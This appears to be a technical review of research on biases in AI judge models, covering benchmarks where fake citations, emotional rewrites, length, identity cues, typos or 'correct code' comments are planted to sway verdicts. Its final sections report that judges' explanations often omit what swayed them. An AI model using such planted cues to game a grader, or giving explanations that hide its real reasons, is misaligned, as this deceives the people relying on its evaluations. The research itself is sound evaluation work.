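For another benchmark, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) rewrites wrong answers to sound definitive and correct ones to sound uncertain, with phrases such as "It is possible that". The correct answers are still correct, but a reader could reasonably find them less helpful.

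Researchers could separate the two effects by editing one answer at a time. If a judge changes its verdict when only the worse answer gains a citation, the citation is the likely cause. But if the verdict changes only when the better answer loses its citation, the judge may have had a sound reason. Zhou and colleagues left the better answer unchanged when they generated data to train more resistant judges.

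The gender and race tests avoid this problem because they change only one answer, but they have another flaw. A judge may mark down an answer that opens with the author's race or gender simply because that information is irrelevant to the question. The race cue changed 55% of the Tulu reward model's correct verdicts, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a sign of discriminatory associations. A control like Lukassen and colleagues' software-engineer note would help separate the two explanations.

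### What the filter removed

Gemini 2.5 Pro is itself a judge, and the number of pairs it removed suggests that the planted features often swayed it.

| Planted feature | Pairs kept out of 500 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 397 | 21% |
| Fake citation | 380 | 24% |
| Gender cue | 327 | 35% |
| Formatting | 304 | 39% |
| Race cue | 297 | 41% |
| Length | 291 | 42% |

The filter would have removed some pairs even without an edit, because strong judges disagree with human preferences fairly often. Such disagreement may account for most of the 21% removed in the emotional-tone test. But the filter rejected twice as many pairs after the race cue, and a sentence about the author's identity can't make the rest of an answer wrong. Gemini was probably reacting to the identity or to the oddness of mentioning it. If so, the filter made the published rates for race and gender too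 low.

The filter can also create flips from wrong verdicts to right ones, which would make the loss of accuracy look smaller. It requires a strong judge to agree with the human preference after the edit but not before it, so some of the surviving pairs may be easier to judge in their edited form.

### Newer judges

Stronger models have since replaced the judges tested in JudgeBiasBench. In November 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 on benchmarks including EvalBiasBench, which has 80 handwritten pairs of answers covering six kinds of bias. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 chose the right answer in 96% to 98% of cases, and Haiku in 76%. EvalBiasBench has no versions of these pairs without the misleading features, so we can't tell from the scores how many of Haiku's mistakes bias caused.

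Subramanian also added a note to wrong answers, claiming that someone had checked them against the reference solution. The three Claude and GPT models reversed only 0.4% to 2.3% of their correct verdicts after seeing the note. Haiku's accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, presumably because the note made the answer look suspicious. However, the prompt told every judge to ignore claims about grading, so the experiment doesn't show how they behave without that instruction. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, had the same prompt but reversed 77% of its correct verdicts.

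The study mainly examines decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. The note reversed less than 5% of correct verdicts for five of these 14 models and between 17% and 49% for the other nine.

Length and elaboration still mislead newer judges to some degree. RM-Bench pairs correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. The judges that write their verdicts were 8.7 to 19.2 points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the correct answer was. GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 points, even though it was instructed not to reward length or formatting by themselves.

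When Subramanian gave two decision models a reference answer and asked only whether each response agreed with it, the loss fell to about zero. For one of them, Jev 1.14, it fell from 12.9 points to 0.1. This method works only for questions with a single checkable answer.

### Searching for unknown biases

All these tests begin with a list of biases that researchers already suspect. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for others. Their system starts with seven known biases and repeats the following steps up to four times:

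1. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer in each pair of a large dataset, using a bias drawn at random from the list.
2. The judge under test compares the answers and explains its verdicts.
3. When the verdict is wrong, the judge has to explain its mistaken reasoning further, which tends to expose more of its preferences.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases it sees in them and merges those that look alike.
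5. The teacher plants each new bias in the wrong answers of JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs with objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

Lai and colleagues ran the search on seven small open models and found between 14 and 48 biases in each, including preferences for novelty and for answers that exactly match a source text. On average, the biases raised the error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 points.

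The rule for accepting a bias is lenient, since any increase in the error rate is enough. For Qwen3-8B, the system accepted "moral licensing" because it raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. The error rate on the unedited pairs varied by as much between rounds of the search. The merging step also leaves near-duplicates, such as "educational value bias" and "educational bias" in the list for the same model.

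The system found the most biases, 48, in the weakest judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign that weaker models are less stable. But that judge was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs. If it guessed on the edited ones, it would be wrong about 50% of the time, so most candidate biases would pass even if they had no effect. The average increases in error are also slightly misleading, because the system discards every candidate that fails to raise the error rate.

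### Two controls for the edits

Some of the added errors may have occurred because the teacher corrected the wrong answer while rewriting it. To test this, Lai and colleagues had another model check whether the two answers in a pair reached the same result. They did in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the edited ones. The two-point rise is too small to explain the average effect, but it's larger than the effects of the weakest biases on the list.

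The other possible explanation is length, because the rewritten answers were longer. Lai and colleagues shortened them to roughly the length of the original answers and retested two judges on RewardBench. They also tested answers that the teacher had only made longer.

| Version of the worse answer | Llama-3.1-8B, error rate | Mistral-7B, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Other biases planted | 46.4% | 54.7% |
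| Other biases planted, then cut | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Lengthened | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Lengthened, then cut | 24.6% | 29.9% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the main cause, because error rates stayed above their original levels after the extra text was cut. But cutting that text removed most of the increase, which fell from 21.5 points to 3.0 for Llama and from 20.0 to 1.4 for Mistral.

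Cutting an answer damages it and may remove part of the planted feature, so this comparison probably underestimates the effect of the other biases. Comparing the two kinds of cut answer is fairer, since both have the same damage. In that comparison, the other biases added 3.3 points of error for Llama and 6.2 for Mistral. The planted content therefore seems to matter, though less than the headline increases suggest.

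In another experiment, Lai and colleagues started the search from five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes. The search instead found biases concerning length, completeness and complexity, and the researchers infer that social biases have little influence on judges. That conflicts with the high rates for identity cues in JudgeBiasBench, although the judges and the cues were different. The search depends on what a judge writes in its explanations, so it could easily miss a preference that the judge never mentions.

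### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also used ten of the discovered biases to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. The teacher rewrote the wrong answer in each of the 620 JudgeBench pairs ten times, once for each bias. Of the resulting 6,200 pairs, the researchers kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both orders. Human annotators then compared the two answers in each pair, and the researchers removed 163 pairs whose answers were equivalent, leaving 1,178.

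| Judge | Error rate, JudgeBench | Error rate, JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

Four of the five judges did no better than chance. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored above chance, but its margin of error includes 50%. Extra length is unlikely to be the main reason, because the new wrong answers are only 8.4% longer on average than the old ones.

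But the planted biases may not account for the whole increase. Qwen3-32B would have misjudged some of the original pairs without any planted feature, and several edited copies of such a pair could easily end up in the benchmark. JudgeBench-Pro therefore contains a disproportionate number of hard questions. If other judges find the same questions hard, their error rates will rise for that reason alone. Measuring the effect of bias would require testing each judge on the unedited versions of the same 1,178 pairs. The annotators' comparison shows that the two answers differ, but not why a judge chose the wrong one.

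JudgeBench-Pro and JudgeBiasBench filter their edited pairs in opposite ways. Zhou and colleagues kept the pairs that a strong judge got right, which tends to lower the measured bias, while Lai and colleagues kept those that a strong judge got wrong, which tends to raise it. So neither benchmark can be used to estimate how often a planted feature would mislead a judge on an ordinary sample of answers.

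### Programs that behave the same after the edit

Experiments with code don't need a second judge to filter the edited answers, because renaming a variable or adding a comment doesn't change what a program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, used such edits to test judges in five programming languages. For each language, they took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They removed the existing comments and asked the judges whether each program did what the task required.

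They then made six kinds of edit to both the correct and the incorrect programs. The table shows the percentage of Python programs that two of the judges accepted as correct.

| Edit | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, incorrect programs | Claude-3.5-Sonnet, correct programs | Claude-3.5-Sonnet, incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 64.2 | 19.3 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 82.8 | 34.7 |
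| Comment: an expert wrote this | 84.6 | 39.2 | 63.2 | 18.7 |
| Comment: a beginner wrote this | 79.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 13.2 |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5 | 17.5 | 48.7 | 14.5 |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 31.0 |
| A function that is never used | 77.7 | 32.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 |

The comment "correct code" made both judges accept more programs, whether or not the programs worked. Claude-3.5-Sonnet accepted nearly twice as many incorrect programs, but its average accuracy across correct and incorrect programs rose slightly, from 72.5% to 74.1%, because it had been rejecting too many correct ones. The comment made the judge more lenient but no worse at telling good code from bad. An experiment that planted the comment only in incorrect programs would have shown a 15-point loss in accuracy but not the gain on correct programs.

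Comments that misdescribed the task did more damage. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 24 percentage points for correct programs and 19 for incorrect ones, so its average accuracy fell. A misleading comment is a flaw in a program, but it doesn't affect whether the code works, which is what the judges had to decide.

Larger models weren't consistently more robust. Averaged across languages, misleading comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. These averages ignore the direction of each shift, so random variation can only increase them. That matters little for shifts this large, but it makes the 3.1-point average for unused functions hard to interpret.

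Moon and colleagues looked more closely at variable names and unused functions with one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Random single-letter names made it stricter, while longer random names made it more lenient, increasingly so as their length grew. Adding eight unused functions raised the share of incorrect programs it accepted from 36.5% to 53.4%. The added functions also made the programs about six times as long, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length.

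They also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving a verdict. The average shift fell from 8.4 points to 4.1 on incorrect programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. Accuracy on the unedited programs also dropped, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

Moon and colleagues first posted the study in May 2025, and the judges it tested are now well behind the best models. It also covers only one task, checking short contest programs. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of code judges, says a common weakness of earlier work is that it relies on single tasks and isolated biases. The audit tests misleading prompts across several coding tasks and difficulty levels.

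## Tests of whether the verdict stays the same

Researchers often have no reliable way to decide which of two essays or pieces of advice is better. They can still check whether an irrelevant edit changes the judge's choice, because this requires only the verdicts before and after the edit. Ye and colleagues based most of CALM on this check in 2024. In November 2026, Subramanian, at Scale AI, gave some of the same edited answers to current judges.

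CALM's main score is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit. Subramanian's study mostly measures accuracy, but it uses the robustness rate for the CALM edits.

### What CALM found in 2024

Ye and colleagues ran most of their tests on two sets of answer pairs. The fact-related set has 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. The alignment set has 439 pairs from five public collections of preference data, covering topics such as code, truthfulness and role-play. They used a third set of 500 open-ended questions to test whether a judge scores an answer differently when it can see that a model has revised it.

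The researchers tested padding and emotional rewrites on the fact-related set, and answer order on the alignment set. They added fake citations to answers in 150 of the alignment pairs. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same. The two "repeat" columns show how often each judge gave the same verdict when it graded the unedited pair again.

| Judge | Repeat, fact-related | Verbosity | Sentiment | Repeat, alignment | Authority | Position |
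|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 99.8 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 90.6 | 66.2 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 99.0 | 91.5 | 65.3 | 85.6 | 84.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 97.7 | 69.9 | 92.5 | 78.7 | 77.6 |
| GLM-4 | 97.0 | 88.7 | 67.9 | 88.4 | 79.6 | 78.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9 | 95.2 | 66.0 | 91.5 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | 99.4 | 88.4 | 65.1 | 90.4 | 77.9 | 76.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo changed about 15% of its verdicts after the researchers added a fake citation and 14% when they repeated the test without one, so the citations had little measurable effect on it. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 34% after a citation and 9% on a plain repeat, which suggests that most of its changes probably came from the citations. These comparisons are approximate because the citation test used only part of the alignment set.

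The sentiment scores average two very different results. When Ye and colleagues made the worse answer sad, angry or fearful, the judges kept 91% to 99% of their verdicts. When they did the same to the better answer, five of the six judges kept only 24% to 38%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo kept about 65%. A bias against emotional language would not change a verdict when the emotion is added to the answer the judge already rejected. The average therefore makes the five judges look about twice as consistent as they were when the emotion was in the better answer.

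Ye and colleagues also found that position bias grew when judges chose among three or four answers, with most robustness rates below 50%. Part of the drop in robustness comes from the scoring. The researchers rotated the answers through every position and counted a judge as consistent only if it chose the same answer each time. A judge that picked at random would pass half the time with two answers, one time in nine with three, and one time in 64 with four.

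### Why close pairs flip more easily

The planted biases changed more verdicts in the alignment set, and Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because its answers are closer in quality. A simple model shows why closeness would matter. Let m be the margin by which a judge prefers one answer, and let b be the extra credit it gives for a feature planted in the other. The verdict changes only if

b > m

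Robustness rates from different datasets are hard to compare because they depend on how close the paired answers are in quality, as well as on the judge's bias. Suppose a judge adds half a point, on a ten-point scale, to any answer with a citation. Adding a citation to the weaker answer would overturn a lead of 0.3 points but not a lead of 2, so the judge would look fragile on close pairs and robust on pairs with a clear winner.

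The comparison between CALM's two sets is weak evidence for this explanation because the researchers planted different features in each. The emotional rewrites, which caused some of the largest changes, were also in the fact-related set. The repeat runs are better evidence because the researchers used the same procedure for both sets. On unedited pairs, judges changed 0.1% to 3% of their verdicts in the fact-related set and 7.5% to 14.4% in the alignment set.

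One of the published examples is a close call of this kind. The judge compared two answers to a question about whether the number of people in extreme poverty has risen or fallen in recent decades. Both answers say that it has fallen. One explains why many people believe otherwise, and the other gives figures from the World Bank. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the explanation, then switched to the figures after Ye and colleagues attached an invented web address to them. Either choice seems defensible, so a small change may have been enough to alter the verdict. The verdict might also have changed without the web address, since the judge ran at a temperature of 0.7.

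The format of the citation made a modest difference. On average, the six judges kept 78% of their verdicts after a fake book reference, 77% after a remark attributed to a famous person, and 82% after a fake web address. The gaps are small for a test with 150 pairs, but the web address changed the fewest verdicts for every judge. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because web addresses are short and familiar to the models, but they didn't test this. An equally simple explanation is that a web address looks less authoritative than a book with an author and a page number.

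### The same edits on newer judges

Subramanian took 150 pairs from each of four CALM sets and reused the edited answers that Ye and colleagues had released. Citations and padding were always added to the worse answer, while the angry, fearful and sad rewrites always replaced the better one.

The judges included several decision models, a kind of model that the company TypeSafe introduced with Jev in September 2026. A developer sends a decision model some text and a question, which must ask for a yes or no, a choice between named options, or a score on a scale. The model reads everything once and returns a probability for each possible answer. It doesn't write out reasons and can't work through a problem step by step.

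Kev-4B is a small open model of this kind, which Jared Palmer built on Qwen3.5-4B. Its training data includes classification tasks, rules and consumer complaints, but no human preferences between answers. To compare two answers, Subramanian asked Kev-4B which was better, swapped their order, asked again and averaged the two probabilities. If the model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55% and A wins.

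The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

| Judge | Fake book | Fake quote | Fake web address | Better answer angry | Better answer fearful | Better answer sad | Worse answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 69 | 70 | 73 | 9 | 29 | 42 | 97 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 71 | 66 | 70 | 14 | 22 | 31 | 97 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 67 | 65 | 68 | 9 | 18 | 21 | 97 |
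| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 69 | 69 | 72 | 31 | 18 | 21 | 94 |
| Kev-4B, comparing | 76 | 75 | 83 | 40 | 14 | 7 | 99 |

Fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every Claude and GPT judge, including the two that reasoned before judging. Kev-4B changed 17% to 25% of its verdicts, and four other decision models, including Jev, changed a similar share, 18% to 28%. With 150 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about seven points, and Kev-4B's advantage is clear only for web addresses.

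The newer judges look no more consistent than the old ones. In a 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 86% of its verdicts after a fake book reference was added to an answer, while Opus 5.5 kept 69% in another study. The two studies used different prompts and samples, so the lower figure doesn't show that judges have become worse.

Subramanian didn't show the Claude and GPT judges the unedited pairs a second time, so some of the 30% may be ordinary variation. Repeats of 50 requests to five other decision models gave the same verdict 96% to 100% of the time. But those requests came from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct and close calls should be rarer.

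The larger uncertainty is whether fake citations fool current judges, because the robustness rate counts changes both toward and away from the cited answer. Suppose a judge prefers the better answer in 70% of pairs and keeps 70% of its verdicts after someone adds citations to the worse answers. Its accuracy could then be anywhere from 40%, if every change favors the cited answer, to 100%, if every change goes against it.

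An initial accuracy of 70% is plausible for these pairs. In 2024, the judges chose the answer labelled as better in only 56% to 75% of the alignment pairs, even when Ye and colleagues told them to solve the problem first. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, nearly nine in ten of the verdicts that changed after a fabricated citation was added moved away from the answer with the citation. The 30% could therefore partly reflect judges penalizing fake sources. If so, Kev-4B's verdicts might be steadier only because it often fails to detect them.

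### Angry answers

The emotional rewrites had a much larger effect than the citations. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 without reasoning each changed 91% of their verdicts when the better answer was rewritten to sound angry. All the judges kept at least 91% of their verdicts when the worse answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, but this is the easy half of the test, as it was in 2024.

Subramanian treats the changes as a bias because the content of the answers stayed the same. Whether that's fair depends on what the judge is supposed to assess. In an example from CALM, the question is whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet first preferred a formal explanation to a jokey one. When the formal answer was rewritten to sound angry, ending with "Get it right!", Claude switched to the jokey answer because the confrontational tone might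 put users off.

Marking down an angry answer is reasonable if the judge is choosing a reply to send to a customer, but it would be a mistake if the judge were only checking facts. Subramanian's prompt puts correctness first, then obedience to instructions, then helpfulness. Both answers in these pairs are supposed to be correct, so a judge following the prompt could legitimately mark the angry answer down as less helpful.

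### An audit of the planted edits

The test assumes that an edit leaves the substance of an answer unchanged. Subramanian checked this by having GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 compare every rewritten answer with its original, with both models reasoning before they judged. A rewrite passed only if both models judged its final answer and substance to be the same as the original's. CALM's test of flawed reasoning is supposed to make the answer worse, so in that test a rewrite passed if both models judged it worse.

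Between 83% and 100% of the rewrites passed in every group except the fake quotes, where only 6% passed. The two models agreed on just 55% of the quotes. They both rejected about half and disagreed about most of the rest.

The template that Ye and colleagues used for the quotes suggests a reason. It produces the name of a real politician or scientist, a year, and a note that the remark came from an interview, but no quoted words. The researchers added this line to the end of the answer, so a reader could easily take it as a new, false claim that the famous person had said the whole answer. A fake book reference is also false, but it doesn't attribute the answer's words to someone else.

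The failed audit undermines the claim that quotes are especially disruptive, since the judges may have been reacting to a change of substance. But it has little effect on the older authority scores. Each score is an average over the three citation formats, and leaving out the quotes raises it by about two points at most. GPT-4o's score would rise from 78.7% to 80.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86.5% to 87.0%.

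The other results also held when Subramanian recalculated the robustness rates using only the rewrites that had passed the audit. The rates changed by a few percentage points at most. For sad rewrites, Opus 5.5's rate went from 42% to 43%. The audit is limited because both auditors were also judges in the experiment. They also checked only whether the substance had changed, not whether an angry tone made the answer less useful, so the audit can't show whether the judges were right to penalise anger.

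### Length and answer order in decision models

CALM tests for length bias by padding the weaker answer. The padding hardly changed any verdicts, but a good judge would usually reject the weaker answer anyway, so this result doesn't show that the judges ignore length.

RM-Bench is a harder test, and decision models did worse on it. Kev-4B chose the correct answer in 87.6% of pairs when that answer was more elaborate, but in only 61.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Across the 14 decision models, this gap ranged from 12.9 points for Jev, which is close to the gap for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, to 33.1 for Clef-flash. Subramanian also ran four of the stronger decision models on the full benchmark of 11,943 pairs. Their gaps were smaller there, at 9.1 to 17.0 points, so the sample may overstate the problem somewhat.

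Grading each answer separately might reduce the bias, since the model doesn't see a longer answer beside a shorter one. Subramanian tried this in two ways. In the first, the model scored each answer from 1 to 6. In the second, it went through a checklist of yes-or-no questions, some general and some that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote for the particular request. The table shows percent accuracy on RM-Bench.

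| Model and method | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, comparing | 87.6 | 80.9 | 61.6 | 26.0 |
| Kev-4B, separate scores | 74.9 | 70.4 | 62.7 | 12.2 |
| Kev-4B, separate checklists | 88.0 | 81.6 | 68.2 | 19.8 |
| pplx-decider 1.2, comparing | 92.0 | 84.9 | 68.7 | 23.3 |
| pplx-decider 1.2, separate checklists | 92.2 | 91.3 | 82.7 | 9.6 |

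Scoring the answers separately halved Kev-4B's accuracy gap between easy pairs and pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate, but mostly by making it worse at the easy pairs. Its accuracy on the others rose by only one point. The checklists worked better, raising accuracy on pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer by 6.6 points for Kev-4B and 14 points for Perplexity's pplx-decider, with no loss elsewhere.

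On the length items in EvalBiasBench, Kev-4B was 47% accurate when it compared answers and 94% accurate when it used checklists. These percentages would be consistent with 8 and 16 correct out of only 17 pairs. One of the general checklist questions is whether the answer is free of "irrelevant, padded or fabricated content", so the improvement may come from asking about padding directly rather than from grading the answers separately.

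Grading each answer separately removes any effect of answer order, which was Kev-4B's weakest point. When Subramanian swapped the answers in JudgeBench pairs, Kev-4B changed 38.6% of its verdicts, compared with 7.7% to 28.9% for the other decision models. Haiku 5.5 changed 29.3% and GPT-5.6 without reasoning changed 9.7%. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 changed 1.4% and Opus 5.5 changed 2.6%.

These last figures reduce the appeal of program judges such as PAJAMA, whose main advantage was that the order of the answers didn't affect their verdicts. That advantage matters much less when the alternative is a frontier model with time to reason than when it is a small or fast model. But JudgeBench answers differ in correctness, and frontier models might be less consistent on the equally good answers that Huang and colleagues used.

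### Typing errors as a planted edit

Ryu and colleagues planted typos, slang and broken punctuation, which add or remove no content words. Unlike a citation or an angry tone, these edits give a judge nothing of substance to react to, so they show whether verdicts change anyway. The judges only had to decide which of two people a text supported, if either, so typing errors shouldn't affect their verdicts, though a judge of writing quality could reasonably mark an answer down for them.

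For the typos, each word had a 30% chance of getting a swapped, missing or mistyped letter. The informal edit replaced words with forms such as "u" and "bc", stretched vowels and added fillers such as "lol". The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| Judge | Lost punctuation | Typos | Informal spelling | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
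| Qwen3-8B | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 12.3 |

Typing errors alone can change a verdict. The three open models always choose their most likely output, so the edits must have caused every change in their verdicts. GPT-5.4 ran through an online service, and Ryu and colleagues didn't repeat its unedited trials, so its 2% may be ordinary variation between runs. Its verdicts changed from "neither" to a person about as often as from a person to "neither", which fits this explanation.

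With all three kinds of error, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer from "neither" to the second person 258 times and to the first person only 30 times. It had already leaned towards the second person on the clean texts. The errors seem to have made the text harder to use, so the model relied more on this preference. Position bias may work similarly when a judge detects little difference between two answers.

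The results suggest that careless typing can't explain the 30% of verdicts that changed after fake citations, at least for strong judges. The comparison is loose because deciding whom a text supports is a different task from choosing the better of two close answers. The 3,822 texts come from only 42 questions, each repeated with 91 pairs of names, and no person checked that the damaged texts kept their meaning.

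### Steady mistakes and justified changes

In CALM's test of flawed reasoning, a judge is correct if it switches to the other answer, according to the paper's appendix. But the main results list the scores, from 92% to 98%, as a "robustness rate". A reader who applied the usual definition of that term would wrongly conclude that the judges had almost always ignored the flaws.

In the 2026 test, Subramanian reports these switches separately as a detection rate, which was 97% for Kev-4B and Haiku 5.5, 93% for Opus 5.5, and 89% to 90% for GPT-5.6. Kev-4B's rate shows that it does react to edits, so a general failure to react doesn't explain why its verdicts stay steady after fake citations.

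Kev-4B with checklists has the opposite problem. It kept 55% to 69% of its verdicts when the better answer was edited to sound angry, fearful or sad, far more than Opus 5.5 did. But it chose the better answer in only 69% of the unedited CALM pairs, against 89% when it compared the answers directly, so some of the verdicts it kept were probably wrong from the start.

In the dictionary example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also missed the same error in both trials. The formal answer correctly says that "laughter" wouldn't be on the page, but it claims that the word comes after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever". Claude called the answer accurate in the clean trial and again after the angry rewrite. CALM recorded that the verdict changed with the tone, but it couldn't record the missed error because it only compares verdicts.

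## Whether judges admit what swayed them

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned against the angry answer in CALM's dictionary example, it explained that the confrontational tone might put users off, so a reader could tell what had changed the verdict. If judges always did this, developers could find biases by reading the explanations, without making edited copies of answers. But in most experiments that check, the explanations don't reveal what swayed the judge.

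### Labels that the explanations leave out

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash to choose between two answers and briefly say why. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair they added two invented labels. Some labels dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950, with wording such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)". Others attributed the answers to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. They then swapped the labels, left the answers in place and asked the judges again.

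The paper defines its "verdict shift rate" as the share of verdicts that flip, but calculates it as the change in how often the judge picks the first answer. GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and in 42% when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 points. This is a net shift, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have flipped.

| Answers | Favored label, other label | GPT-4o, shift in points | Gemini-2.5-Flash, shift in points |
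|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | 2025, 1950 | 30 | 16 |
| ELI5 | Expert, unknown | 18 | – |
| ELI5 | Human, unknown | 7 | 3 |
| ELI5 | Human, language model | 4 | 6 |
| LitBench | 2025, 1950 | 16 | 4 |
| LitBench | Human, unknown | 14 | 6 |
| LitBench | Human, language model | 16 | 22 |

The judges never mentioned a label in their explanations, and instead credited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. A judge could fairly prefer the newer of two answers to a science question, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date, but it should then have mentioned the date.

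The prompt made an honest explanation less likely. It told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, so those were the obvious reasons to give. It also asked for the choice before the reason, so the model had already chosen when it began to explain. Zheng and colleagues' pairwise prompt asks for the explanation first, which at least allows the reasoning to affect the verdict.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict may still not mention what swayed them. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a keyword search on 4,560 reasoning traces and found no mention of a planted remark about the verdict's consequences. But the search also found no uses of ordinary words such as "consequence" or "production". Their absence is surprising in discussions of harmful advice and suggests that the search may have failed.

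Swapping the labels also measures only part of their effect. Gemini chose the first story in 79% to 85% of pairs when the labels were "human" and "unknown", but in only 53% to 58% when they were "language model" and "unknown". This drop of more than 25 points doesn't appear in the shift scores, which compare only the two arrangements of the same labels. Marioriyad and colleagues report no results without labels, so it's unclear whether the 2025 label helped an answer or the 1950 label hurt it.

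### Labels that the explanations do mention

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. But two of the judges, Qwen3-235B and Gemma-3-27B, often mentioned the labels when they judged ELI5 answers.

| Judge | Answers | Label | Shift in points | Explanations mentioning the label |
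|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | LitBench | Education | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ELI5 | Date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | Ethnicity | 3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | Gender | 2 | 0% |

The date label changed most of Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts, but the model's explanations gave no hint of it. GPT-4o's explanations also gave no hint of gender, which had almost no effect on its verdicts. A reader who saw only the explanations couldn't tell which model had been swayed more.

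A judge may also mention a label that didn't sway it, perhaps because the label is in the prompt or only to dismiss it. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations, yet the label barely changed its choices overall. Some verdicts may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out, but the small overall shift gives no reason to think that ethnicity decided 46% of them.

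A better measure would be how often the judge gives the label as a reason when its verdict changes. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used this approach for hiring, loan and admissions decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A response that only repeated a fact from the application didn't count as citing it. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and an acceptable weakness in the other.

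Even with a better definition, someone has to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a model that searched reasoning traces for acknowledgements of bias agreed only moderately with human annotators. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) counted words about sources and citations in judges' explanations and found them even when the judge had called a tie, so it distinguishes noticing a cue from using it.

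Most of these judges are old, but newer ones still respond to cues in the prompt. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 7% of its correct verdicts when given a deliberately weak hint against its initial choice.

### CALM's open and hidden influences

Ye and colleagues call a bias "explicit" if the judge states the preference and "implicit" if it affects the verdict without appearing in the explanation. They classify the bias toward fake citations as explicit, because judges said they favored answers that had them. In their example of an implicit bias, judges gave higher scores when they knew a model had revised its answer, but never mentioned the revision as a reason. The contrast is plausible, but the published examples support it less well than the paper suggests.

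In the paper's example for citations, the question about extreme poverty, GPT-3.5-Turbo switched to an answer after an invented web address was added to it. The judge praised the answer for "citing specific statistics from the World Bank", which were there before the edit, and didn't mention the address. The address may have made the statistics look more credible, but the paper is wrong to say that the judge cited the fake reference as justification.

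In the example for revised answers, GPT-4o answered a question about where a man who has to dig a well might be living, polished its answer, and then graded both versions. It gave the original a 6 and the polished answer a 7, but it gave the polished answer an 8 when the prompt also included the conversation in which it made the revision. None of its explanations mentioned the revision.

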